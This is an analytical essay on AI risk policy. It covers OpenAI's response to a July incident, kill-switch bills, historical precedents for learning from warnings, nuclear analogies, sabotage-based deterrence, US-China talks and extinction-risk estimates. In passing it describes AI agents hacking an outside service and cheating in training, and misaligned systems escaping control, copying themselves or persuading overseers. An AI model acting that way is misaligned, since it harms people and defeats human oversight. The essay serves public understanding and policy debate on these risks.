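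A more basic mismatch is that a shutdown power helps with the last of the four steps, while OpenAI failed at an earlier step and could already stop its tests.

Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If Congress doesn't, someone will have to reintroduce it, though Lieu will then be part of the leadership setting the agenda in a Democratic House.

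The Senate has moved no faster. In September it blocked Republican John Kennedy's attempt to fast-track a similar proposal, the AI Emergency Button Act (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). That week Everett and Gold judged that Congress had essentially run out of time to act before the midterm elections (*Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, 2026).

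The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, comes much closer to meeting the backlash criterion. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on it. By early December it had not become law. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reported that Casar's priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

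### How much the incident explains

The incident clearly contributed to OpenAI's new safeguards, because the company said so and the changes match the failures. But OpenAI also cited how capable its upcoming Astra model would be, so it might have introduced some of the same controls without the incident.

The AI Kill Switch Act is less clearly a response to the incident than its timing suggests. A draft of the bill is time-stamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. Lieu also cites an episode from June, when a Commerce Department export order led to Anthropic's two most powerful models going offline. He argued that the government had to improvise with a trade rule not designed for AI emergencies. The incident did give his existing proposal publicity and urgency. In August he cited continuing hacks by AI agents as a reason to pass it this year, according to Office of Congressman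 Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

The causes of the later events are even harder to establish. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's test results. The company had tightened its alignment requirements after July, which may have made cancellation more likely, but nobody can know whether it would have cancelled the model under the old ones. Sanders and Casar introduced their ban in the same month as Coxon's warning about Anthropic, so the July attack was only one of several possible influences.

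By December, the warning had led to rapid changes at the company responsible but no new federal law. Four and a half months is a short time for Congress to pass a law, but OpenAI released several more powerful models in that period.

### Learning from fires and crashes

A fire in the Apollo 1 spacecraft killed three astronauts during a launch rehearsal in January 1967. Investigators concluded that a damaged wire had probably started it. Pure oxygen and flammable materials in the cabin helped it spread, and the crew could not open the hatch in time. NASA redesigned the hatch, replaced many of the flammable materials and stopped using pure oxygen in the cabin on the launch pad. Six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded.

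*Will there be warning shots?* argues that NASA could learn from the fire because its engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, whereas AI companies retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it. OpenAI's investigation a year later went further than this, tracing much of the cheating to particular features of training, but it did not identify a faulty part inside the model that engineers could replace.

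NASA never proved exactly how the fire started either, but removing the conditions that had made a spark deadly still worked. AI developers can do something similar by removing impossible tasks or cutting off internet access. The method is less reliable against a capable agent, which may look for another route when one is closed.

Aviation has an even better record. American investigators study every airliner crash in detail, and *Will there be warning shots?* puts the rate of fatal accidents below one in 20 million flight hours. Yet even in aviation, a clear warning has failed to bring a correction in time. When a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, investigators soon suspected software that had repeatedly pushed the nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its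 lifetime. It told pilots how to respond and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Less than five months after the first crash, a second killed 157 people in Ethiopia, and regulators around the world grounded the plane.

Aviation became safe because people survived many such mistakes and could try again, which a failed first critical try would not allow.

### The ozone layer and COVID-19

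The ozone treaty shows that most of the world's governments can agree to correct a danger before it becomes a disaster. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone, and several countries restricted their use in sprays. When scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, diplomats had already spent years discussing a treaty. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before scientists had finished confirming that CFCs had caused the hole. They later strengthened it from a partial cut to a phase-out and created a fund to help poorer countries comply. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

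The ozone hole meets nearly all the criteria. It surprised even the experts, its suspected cause was specific, and a response was ready. The effort to cut CFCs also had advantages that a halt to advanced AI would lack. A few companies made most of the CFCs and could sell substitutes. Countries did not expect to gain military power by cheating. Governments could also start with modest cuts and tighten them as the evidence improved, because no single year of emissions would do irreversible harm.

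COVID-19 was a far larger shock, with perhaps 15 to 35 million excess deaths worldwide. It led to an impressive emergency response, including vaccines in less than a year, but much less work to prevent the next pandemic. Most governments have done surprisingly little to clean indoor air, monitor sewage or store protective equipment, all of which could reduce the danger.

*Will there be warning shots?* focuses on experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Scientists had not ruled out a laboratory accident as the source of COVID-19, and few laboratories do such experiments, so restricting them would have been a sensible precaution that imposed little burden. In August 2025 the experiments were still largely unrestricted worldwide, although the United States was moving to stop funding them. The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 had made the subject more political, which may have made agreement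 harder. Countries did learn something, since they adopted a pandemic agreement through the World Health Organization in 2025.

Comparing the ozone hole with COVID-19 suggests that the size of a shock matters less in prompting correction than an agreed cause and an affordable remedy. Two cases cannot establish this, but they give reason to doubt that a large enough AI disaster would settle the argument over AI risk by itself.

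### Nuclear close calls

Nuclear weapons are a closer precedent because governments saw them as essential to their security, as many now see AI. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 led to two quick corrections, one of which was a hotline between the American and Soviet governments. During the crisis, American officials had needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed to set up the hotline in June 1963, and it was working by the end of August. It carried typed messages, which were less likely than phone calls to cause misunderstandings. American and Soviet leaders used it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967.

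In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain also signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, largely because of public fear of fallout, which had grown after the Castle Bravo test. The crisis helped them reach agreement, but as with the ozone treaty, a response was already available when the shock came.

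Neither measure stopped the arms race. Tests continued underground, and the world's stockpile more than doubled between the crisis and its peak in 1986.

Later false alarms led to narrower repairs:

| Year | False alarm | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Data from a training exercise appeared on American warning screens as a large Soviet attack | The United States built a separate site for such exercises |
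| 1980 | A faulty computer chip costing less than a dollar produced warnings of incoming missiles | Engineers replaced the chip and improved error checking |
| 1983 | A Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for missile launches | Soviet engineers changed the system to reduce such errors |
| 1995 | Russian radar crews took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile | Russia and the United States later agreed to open a joint warning centre, but never did |

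These repairs made particular errors less likely to recur, but both countries kept large numbers of missiles ready to launch within minutes, so a new kind of error could still have started a war. OpenAI's changes after July have the same limitation. They should make another message board easier to catch, but they leave open whether the company should keep building more capable agents.

Sometimes the people who most needed a warning did not know about it. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to some accounts, the captain wanted to prepare the torpedo, but another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. The story did not become widely known until 2002. The Soviet Union also kept the 1983 false alarm secret. AI companies have similar reasons to hide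 embarrassing incidents, which is an argument for laws that require them to report those incidents.

Nuclear close calls therefore led to corrections, but mostly of the fault each one had exposed. Survivorship bias also makes it impossible to tell from this history how well such repairs work.

### Whether safety work could make failure worse

If small failures teach people something, preventing them could be a mistake. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI SAFETY*, compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is just over a metre above the ground and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would only help her climb higher before she falls, so it would be kinder to refuse.

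Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A serious safety failure will happen. (They suggest one that directly kills at least 10,000 people.)
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety measures make AI likely to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues present it as a puzzle that reasoning which looks sound leads to the hard-to-believe conclusion that people should not work on AI safety. They don't apply this reasoning to sterilising surgical instruments, for example, because clean instruments do not become more dangerous over time.

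Optimists reject the first premise because they think safety could improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment, and that near-perfect safety requires precise control while destruction does not. They add that even if AI improves protection and danger equally, the danger will sometimes outpace protection by chance. These are good reasons to expect failures, but they do not make one certain. People could also decide not to build more powerful systems.

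A simple model shows how much depends on the other assumptions. Suppose that AI passes through ten levels of power. A failure at any of the first five is survivable, and a failure at any of the last five is an existential catastrophe. Let x be the chance of at least one failure in the first five levels, y the chance of one in the last five, and c the chance that people respond to early failure by correcting the problem for good. Otherwise they carry on as before. The probability of an existential catastrophe is

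$$P = (1 - cx)\,y$$

The last column uses the 24 per cent chance of correction from the four-step example:

| Chance of failure at each level | Catastrophe if early failure always leads to correction | Catastrophe if it does so 24% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 56% |
| 10% | 24% | 37% |
| 5% | 18% | 21% |
| 10% at the first five, 20% at the last five | 40% | 61% |

If people always learn from early failure, halving the risk at each level from 20 to 10 per cent makes a catastrophe slightly more likely, as Cappelen and colleagues fear. Halving the risk again makes a catastrophe less likely than it was at the start. In this model, reducing the risk equally at every level can backfire only if c is more than a half, so safety work always helps if people usually fail to learn. The argument against safety work therefore depends on people responding well to warnings, and the record of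 COVID-19 and the nuclear false alarms gives little reason to assume that they will.

The last row of the table is more worrying because safety work there halves the risk from weak systems but does nothing about powerful ones, so it makes a catastrophe more likely whether or not people usually learn from warnings. Training a model until its misbehaviour no longer shows could have this effect. Monitoring has the opposite effect, because it reveals failures while the systems are still weak.

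Cappelen and colleagues accept that some measures are better than chalk, such as handles fixed to the rock, which make a fall less likely and which the climber can grab to slow herself if she slips. Better security at AI companies might be a handle, since it could prevent some failures and limit the damage from others. But it might also give companies the confidence to build something more powerful, which would make it partly chalk.

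## How the nuclear comparison is used

Nuclear weapons are the obvious comparison for anyone who wants governments to take AI seriously, because governments already take nuclear weapons seriously. Some people use the comparison to rank AI among the gravest dangers, some to find a model for international control, and others to predict how rival countries will behave. It can work for one of these purposes and fail for another. For example, AI could be as dangerous as nuclear war and still need completely different controls.

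### Ranking AI beside nuclear war

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped to develop the methods behind today's AI. According to the Center's *Statement on AI Risk*, the aim was to make the worst risks easier to discuss and to show how many experts took them seriously.

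The statement gives no probabilities, so someone could sign it and still think nuclear war much more likely than an AI disaster. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further, with a headline that put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". Even that would be a modest claim if taken literally, because most analysts expect a nuclear war to leave survivors. The signatures are good evidence that the worry is common among experts, but none of the signatories had seen a system that could cause extinction.

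In *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares give ten reasons why they think superintelligence would be much harder to manage than nuclear weapons. Four of the reasons are about traits that a superintelligence would have and nuclear weapons lack: being smarter than humanity, copying itself, improving itself and making its own plans. These are the most important differences, but they only matter if someone builds a superintelligence, and they are not evidence of how likely that is.

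Other reasons on the list concern how people treat the two technologies, and anyone can check them today. No start-up is increasing the world's nuclear stockpile tenfold every year. A laboratory that builds one bomb cannot deploy 100,000 copies a week later. Physicists agree that nuclear explosions kill people, while AI researchers disagree about whether superintelligence would be dangerous at all. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that engineers can calculate roughly how powerful a nuclear weapon will be. This is usually true, though Castle Bravo was an exception.

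They concede that AI could be easier in one respect, because people who fully understood AI could choose how a system thinks, whereas nobody can choose the physics of a nuclear reactor. However, their list leaves out the ways nuclear weapons are worse. Thousands already exist, some ready to launch within minutes, and they could kill hundreds of millions of people without any new invention.

*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), a critique in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, lists several of the same differences as Yudkowsky and Soares. Software is easy to copy, private companies lead AI development, and better AI keeps bringing further advantages, whereas a country gains little from its ten-thousandth warhead. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that AI is the graver danger, while Klyman and Piliero conclude that most of the methods that limited the spread of nuclear weapons would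 not work on AI. Both conclusions could be true, in which case AI would be more dangerous than nuclear weapons and its spread would be harder to limit.

In *Today's AI Threat*, another Bulletin article, from February 2024, Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack object to the image of sudden destruction. They expect AI to disrupt global systems in complex and uncertain ways, so they compare it to nuclear winter instead. Their examples of disruption are disinformation, political polarisation and fake media. They also warn that equating AI with a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous.

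Nuclear winter is a good comparison for what Kasirzadeh calls accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms weaken society until it collapses. It is a poor comparison for an AI takeover, because soot eventually clears and does not stop anyone from rebuilding. Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack mostly describe the AI of 2024, so their argument does not show that the threat from a superintelligence would be equally slow or diffuse.

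### Why the first plan for nuclear control failed

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed an agency for AI like the one that inspects nuclear plants. Others want to concentrate the most advanced AI research in a single international project. That idea goes back to 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons.

In March of that year, a group of American officials and advisers, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspections alone could not stop countries from secretly using civilian nuclear plants to make bombs. They proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and run the most dangerous plants. Cheating would be easier to recognise, because a country that opened its own uranium mine would be breaking the rules whatever it said the uranium was for.

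The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations in June. Under his plan, no country could use its Security Council veto to protect violators from punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted to ban nuclear weapons first and start inspections later, and to keep its veto.

The order of steps each country preferred would have left the other exposed. The American plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while the United States still had nuclear weapons. The Soviet plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. A United Nations commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union abstained and the plan was never adopted. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb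 in 1949.

Even a better plan might have failed. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on the history of arms races, attributes the failure of early control proposals to a lack of American interest and to Stalin's paranoia and distrust. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered an urgent effort to build a bomb, and the United States tested two more bombs in July 1946, during the negotiations.

An agreement on superintelligence would raise the same problem of who goes first. The country with the better AI would want to keep its lead until inspections worked, and its rival would want the leader to stop immediately. But one reason to negotiate early is that no country has a superintelligence yet, so neither would have to give up a finished weapon.

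### How nuclear inspectors work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has a more limited role than Baruch's authority would have had, since it doesn't own mines or run power plants. Under a treaty that opened for signature in 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any, and the agency checks that they are not diverting nuclear material.

Much of the work resembles a shop's stocktaking. A plant reports how much uranium or plutonium it has, and inspectors weigh containers, take samples and compare the results with the records. If B is the amount at the beginning of a period, I the amount that came in, O the amount that went out and E the amount left at the end, then the missing amount is

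$$M = B + I - O - E$$

M should be close to zero, but no measurement is perfect. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount a country would need for its first bomb. If a plant handled 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1 per cent, the measurement could be off by 80 kilograms, ten times the amount needed for a first bomb. Inspectors therefore also use cameras, tamper-proof seals and swabs that pick up traces of undeclared work.

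Checking what a country has declared does not reveal what it has hidden. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting for years. In response, the IAEA drew up rules that give inspectors wider access in countries that accept the rules. The agency still cannot force a country to comply. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb three years later.

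Nuclear weapons have spread less than many people feared. In 1963 President Kennedy thought that 15 or more countries might have them by the mid-1970s, but only nine have them today. Inspections helped limit the spread, as did alliances and pressure from the superpowers.

The IAEA mainly inspects countries that have no nuclear weapons. An agreement on superintelligence would have to restrain the countries with the best AI, so the arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union are a closer model. From 1988, the two countries sent inspectors to each other's missile sites.

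### Chips and data centres as the new uranium

Computing power is the nearest thing AI has to fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a bomb. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues for tracking it in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays from RAND. Developers need huge numbers of specialised chips to train the best models. Nvidia designs many of those chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them, and ASML in the Netherlands supplies machines essential for making them. Governments could therefore track most of the chips by watching a few companies.

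A large AI data centre may be easier to find than a uranium enrichment plant, but it is much harder to tell what it is doing. The data centre's power supply is hard to hide, whereas Iran built one of its enrichment plants inside a mountain. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, which is about 3 to 5 per cent for most power stations and generally about 90 per cent for weapons. No measurement of a chip shows whether it has been answering customers' questions or helping to build a superintelligence.

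Brundage suggests combining special hardware with checks on the software, so that a developer could prove it was obeying the rules without revealing its secrets. He also warns that a country can use chips located in another country, and that better algorithms let a developer achieve more with the same number of chips.

Countries can separate civilian nuclear power from bomb-making. The United States has nuclear energy agreements with nearly 50 countries, under which they can generate electricity without enriching uranium themselves. Klyman and Piliero point out that AI uses can't be separated this way, because a system that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. An agreement on superintelligence might avoid this problem by limiting the largest training projects or fully automated AI research, whatever their purpose. But the limit would be expensive, because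 companies also want the most capable systems for ordinary business.

The biggest difference is that AI spreads more easily than nuclear weapons. Someone who steals a model's weights can copy them as often as they like, which a thief can't do with a bomb. Klyman and Piliero also note that people can cheaply remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. Private companies would be harder to supervise than a few government laboratories. In 2023, companies built 51 notable AI models and governments built two.

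Controls on chips would also become less effective over time. A nuclear bomb still needs several kilograms of fissile material, much as it did in 1945, but the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI falls as methods improve. If a dangerous system needed 100,000 chips today and the number required halved every year, about 800 would be enough in seven years. Rendall and colleagues expect that many people could eventually develop superintelligence on widely available hardware. Chip controls could therefore delay superintelligence but would not prevent it forever without other measures.

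Klyman and Piliero prefer treaties that limit what countries do with a technology. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to warn each other about dangerous naval manoeuvres, and countries could similarly announce their largest training runs. These rules are better suited to dangers that governments create deliberately, such as AI propaganda campaigns, than to misalignment, because a government could follow them all and still lose control of its own system.

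### How nuclear deterrence works

The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a full-scale war against each other. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, attribute this largely to the threat of a second strike, which works as follows:

1. Each country can destroy the other's cities without first defeating its army.
2. Neither can destroy all of the other's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack, because some are on submarines or in other places that are hard to find.
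3. A country that attacked first would therefore expect devastating retaliation.
4. Both governments know this, and both would rather survive, so neither attacks.

The second step is stronger than it may look. Suppose that a country has 400 weapons, and that a surprise attack has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all of them is

$$0.99^{400} \approx 0.018$$

or less than 2 per cent. On average, four would survive. This assumes that each weapon's fate is independent of the others, so an attack that disabled the whole command system could do much better.

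The political scientist James Fearon uses this reasoning to argue that even superintelligence is unlikely to make nuclear weapons obsolete. In his chapter of the RAND collection, he compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. North Korea has a tiny economy and only 7 per cent as many people as the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade.

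To escape this situation, a country with superintelligence would need either to destroy all its enemy's nuclear weapons in one attack or to stop every weapon from reaching its cities. Fearon doubts the country could be confident of either, because it could not rehearse such an attack. Its enemy could also respond by disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, adding decoys or smuggling bombs across the border. An enemy general could choose a plan by tossing a coin in private, and a superintelligence could not predict the result.

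These are good reasons to doubt that a country could use superintelligence to conquer a nuclear power. But Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that act on their own. Carlsmith suggests that such a system might be harder to deter than a government. Fearon also admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash leaders or the people who control the weapons, though he is not sure nuclear weapons would be among the five biggest problems in that case.

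He also questions whether anyone can usefully define an intelligence that people cannot imagine. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Before modern medicine, people could hardly have imagined viruses, yet biological warfare became a danger. The reply is fair, but it shows only that superintelligence might be dangerous, not that it could overcome any particular defence.

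### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence for AI. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tries to dominate the world with AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this already describes the relationship between the leading AI powers, even without a treaty.

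The clearest trigger would be a project in which AI systems did all the research needed to build their successors. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person. Rivals would feel threatened whether or not the project went as planned. If its builders kept control, they could dominate everyone else, and if they lost control, the AI system itself could threaten every country. Rivals could respond with increasingly serious measures:

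1. Spying on the developer's staff, messages and buildings.
2. Secretly damaging a training run so that the new model performs badly.
3. Openly hacking a data centre or its power supply.
4. Attacking the data centre with missiles or other weapons.
5. Threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI.

For the threat of sabotage to work, each country must be able to see what its rivals are building and tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs ordinary chatbots. Each must also know what would provoke an attack, so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a wider war. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could examine a data centre's code and report only whether it complied with the rules.

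Data centres would also have to remain vulnerable. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be more willing to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to reach a similar understanding not to fortify their data centres. They estimate that a large underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and could cost several hundred billion dollars. They also recommend building data centres far from cities to protect civilians.

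### Where the threat of sabotage could fail

A nuclear attack is a much clearer trigger for a response than AI taking over research. That can happen gradually, as it has begun to at OpenAI, and it is hard to say what share of the work AI would have to do to justify an attack by another country. A government that acted too early would be attacking an ordinary business, but it might be too late if it waited for certainty.

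One weakness of sabotage as a deterrent is that it has to come before the disaster, whereas a nuclear submarine can retaliate after an attack. If a country's AI project succeeded, its superintelligence might block any sabotage, and if the system escaped, it might already have copied itself elsewhere. Rivals would therefore be under pressure to act on incomplete evidence.

Secret sabotage has another drawback. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable, which makes it easier to disguise an attack as bad luck. This can delay a project, but a developer who never suspects sabotage will try again. If developers are too quick to suspect it, they might blame a rival for an ordinary software fault.

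In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that deterrence could slow AI development but doubt that it could stop it permanently. Sabotage could also escalate into war. Better security makes it harder for thieves to steal a model and for a misaligned model to escape, but if developers became very good at resisting hackers and other saboteurs, the danger of war would grow because rivals would have only missiles left.

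Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking another nuclear power to stop research that looks harmless. They think an attack would be more likely if the other country's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion, and they note that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. MAIM is therefore more convincing as a warning about what frightened governments might do than as a way to keep the peace. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still protect countries from conquest, governments would also have less reason to fear a rival's success, though the rival might still lose control of its AI.

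### Why the winner could lose too

In an ordinary arms race, a country that builds a better weapon gains an advantage over its rivals, but a country that built a misaligned superintelligence might be its first victim. A simple model shows how much this changes the incentives.

Suppose that two rival governments are deciding whether to race to superintelligence. Each values victory at 100 points, the present balance of power at 50 and defeat at 0. A country that races alone will win unless it loses control of its AI, which has a probability of q. Loss of control is C points worse than defeat, for both countries. Racing alone is better than mutual restraint only if

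$$100(1-q) - Cq > 50$$

which means that q must be less than 50/(100 + C).

| How bad leaders think loss of control would be | C | Risk above which restraint is better |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than defeat | 0 | 50% |
| As far below defeat as victory is above it | 100 | 25% |
| Ten times as far below defeat | 1,000 | 4.5% |

If the risks were higher than these, neither country would gain by breaking an agreement it trusted the other to keep. If q were zero, as it roughly is for ordinary weapons, each country would always be tempted to cheat.

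Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials could accept a risk of 10 per cent or more rather than fall behind. They would prefer a limit close to three in a million, which they say the physicist Arthur Compton set for the risk that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere.

Fear of a rival could still start a race that neither country wants. In the middle row of the table, suppose that the risk of losing control is 30 per cent if one country races alone and 40 per cent if both do. If both race with an equal chance of winning, each can expect −10 points. A country that stays out while its rival races can expect −30, so it would join the race, even though both countries would get 50 by holding back. Inspections could help by giving each government evidence that the other is not racing.

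The model assumes that leaders believe the danger is real. But Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them less likely to attack a rival's project but also less likely to slow their own. There could also be many developers rather than two governments, and the least cautious might then decide the outcome. If 20 developers each had an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, there would be a 64 per cent chance of at least one going ahead.

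The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that racing could make AI safer, because with a comfortable lead the United States could slow down at the critical moment and use the extra time to work on alignment. Rendall and colleagues object that this would work only if China did not attack during the race and the American government used its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would do so.

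They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, at least judging by what it says and does in public. Governments have misjudged their rivals before. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, but by 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead. China could have a secret project, but if it doesn't, American talk of a race could persuade it to start one.

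A country worried about its rivals losing control has a reason to help them. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think countries could share solutions to the alignment problem in the same way. But a method that makes AI more obedient might also make it more useful for war, so governments may be reluctant to share everything they learn.

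### What the United States and China have agreed

In September 2026 the United States and China held their first talks on AI since Donald Trump returned to the presidency. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) noted that Trump was publicly rejecting limits on AI at the time. Trump then met Chinese president Xi Jinping in Washington. On 26 September both governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026).

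In China's cautious written account of the September talks, Xi told Trump that the countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). Misuse is a different problem from misalignment, although a channel for incidents could help with both. The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, so the term may mean any kind of AI in an American statement.

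A channel for governments to report AI incidents to each other resembles the hotline set up after the Cuban missile crisis, but they can only use it to warn about incidents that someone has recognised. It would not have helped with the attack on Hugging Face until OpenAI understood what its agents were doing.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). The next day, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control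 of military SI*, November 2026). More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

Xi and President Joe Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put this in writing. Bessent's version would cover far more decisions, but without a text it is unclear whether a human would have to approve each attack or only supervise the system that chose it.

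Keeping humans involved could reduce the risk of what Brundage calls a flash war, in which automated weapons react to one another and cause serious harm before anyone can stop them. It would not address a misaligned system that ignored its instructions or persuaded the humans to approve its actions. By early December, the two countries had publicly committed to talk about AI incidents, and there was a spoken account of a military agreement, but they had published no agreement to limit or inspect the development of superintelligence.

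### Which features carry over

| Feature of nuclear weapons | Does it carry over to AI? |
|---|---|
| They could harm every country | Yes, if a misaligned system became powerful enough |
| They already exist and have killed people | No, superintelligence is still hypothetical |
| They need scarce materials that governments can track | Partly, because chips are trackable but developers may need fewer of them as methods improve |
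| Inspectors can tell weapons material from power-station fuel | No, the same chips and models have both safe and dangerous uses |
| A thief gets only what they can carry away | No, anyone who steals a model can copy it |
| An attack is unmistakable | No, AI could take over research gradually |
| A country can wait for an attack before it retaliates | No, sabotage would have to come before the project succeeded |
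| Retaliation threatens something the enemy values | Yes between governments, but perhaps not against a misaligned AI system |
| Rivals both benefit from preventing accidents | Yes, because loss of control could harm every country, including the builder |

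## Probability estimates and what irreversibility means for decisions

If losing control of a superintelligence would be much worse than losing a race to build one, rival governments would do better to hold back even when the risk of losing control is only a few per cent. Whether the risk is that high is a matter of opinion. Estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe range from almost zero to near certainty, and they often refer to different outcomes and time periods.

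### AI beside other hazards

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the chance that each of several hazards would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament considered a narrower outcome, estimating the chance that each hazard would cause human extinction by 2100. The organisers counted a fall in the world's population to below 5,000 as extinction. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants were experts on the hazards and superforecasters, who had a proven record of predicting events. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

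| Hazard | Ord, 2020 | Superforecasters, 2022 (median) | Experts, 2022 (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural hazards other than disease | 0.01% | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 3% |
| All causes | 17% | 1% | 6% |

Ord's figures are higher partly because they include catastrophes that people survive, such as permanent disempowerment. But McAleese points out that Ord's 10 per cent for AI assumes that humanity will work hard to reduce the risk. In 2024 Ord judged that the danger from nuclear war had grown and that from climate change had shrunk, but he did not publish a new table.

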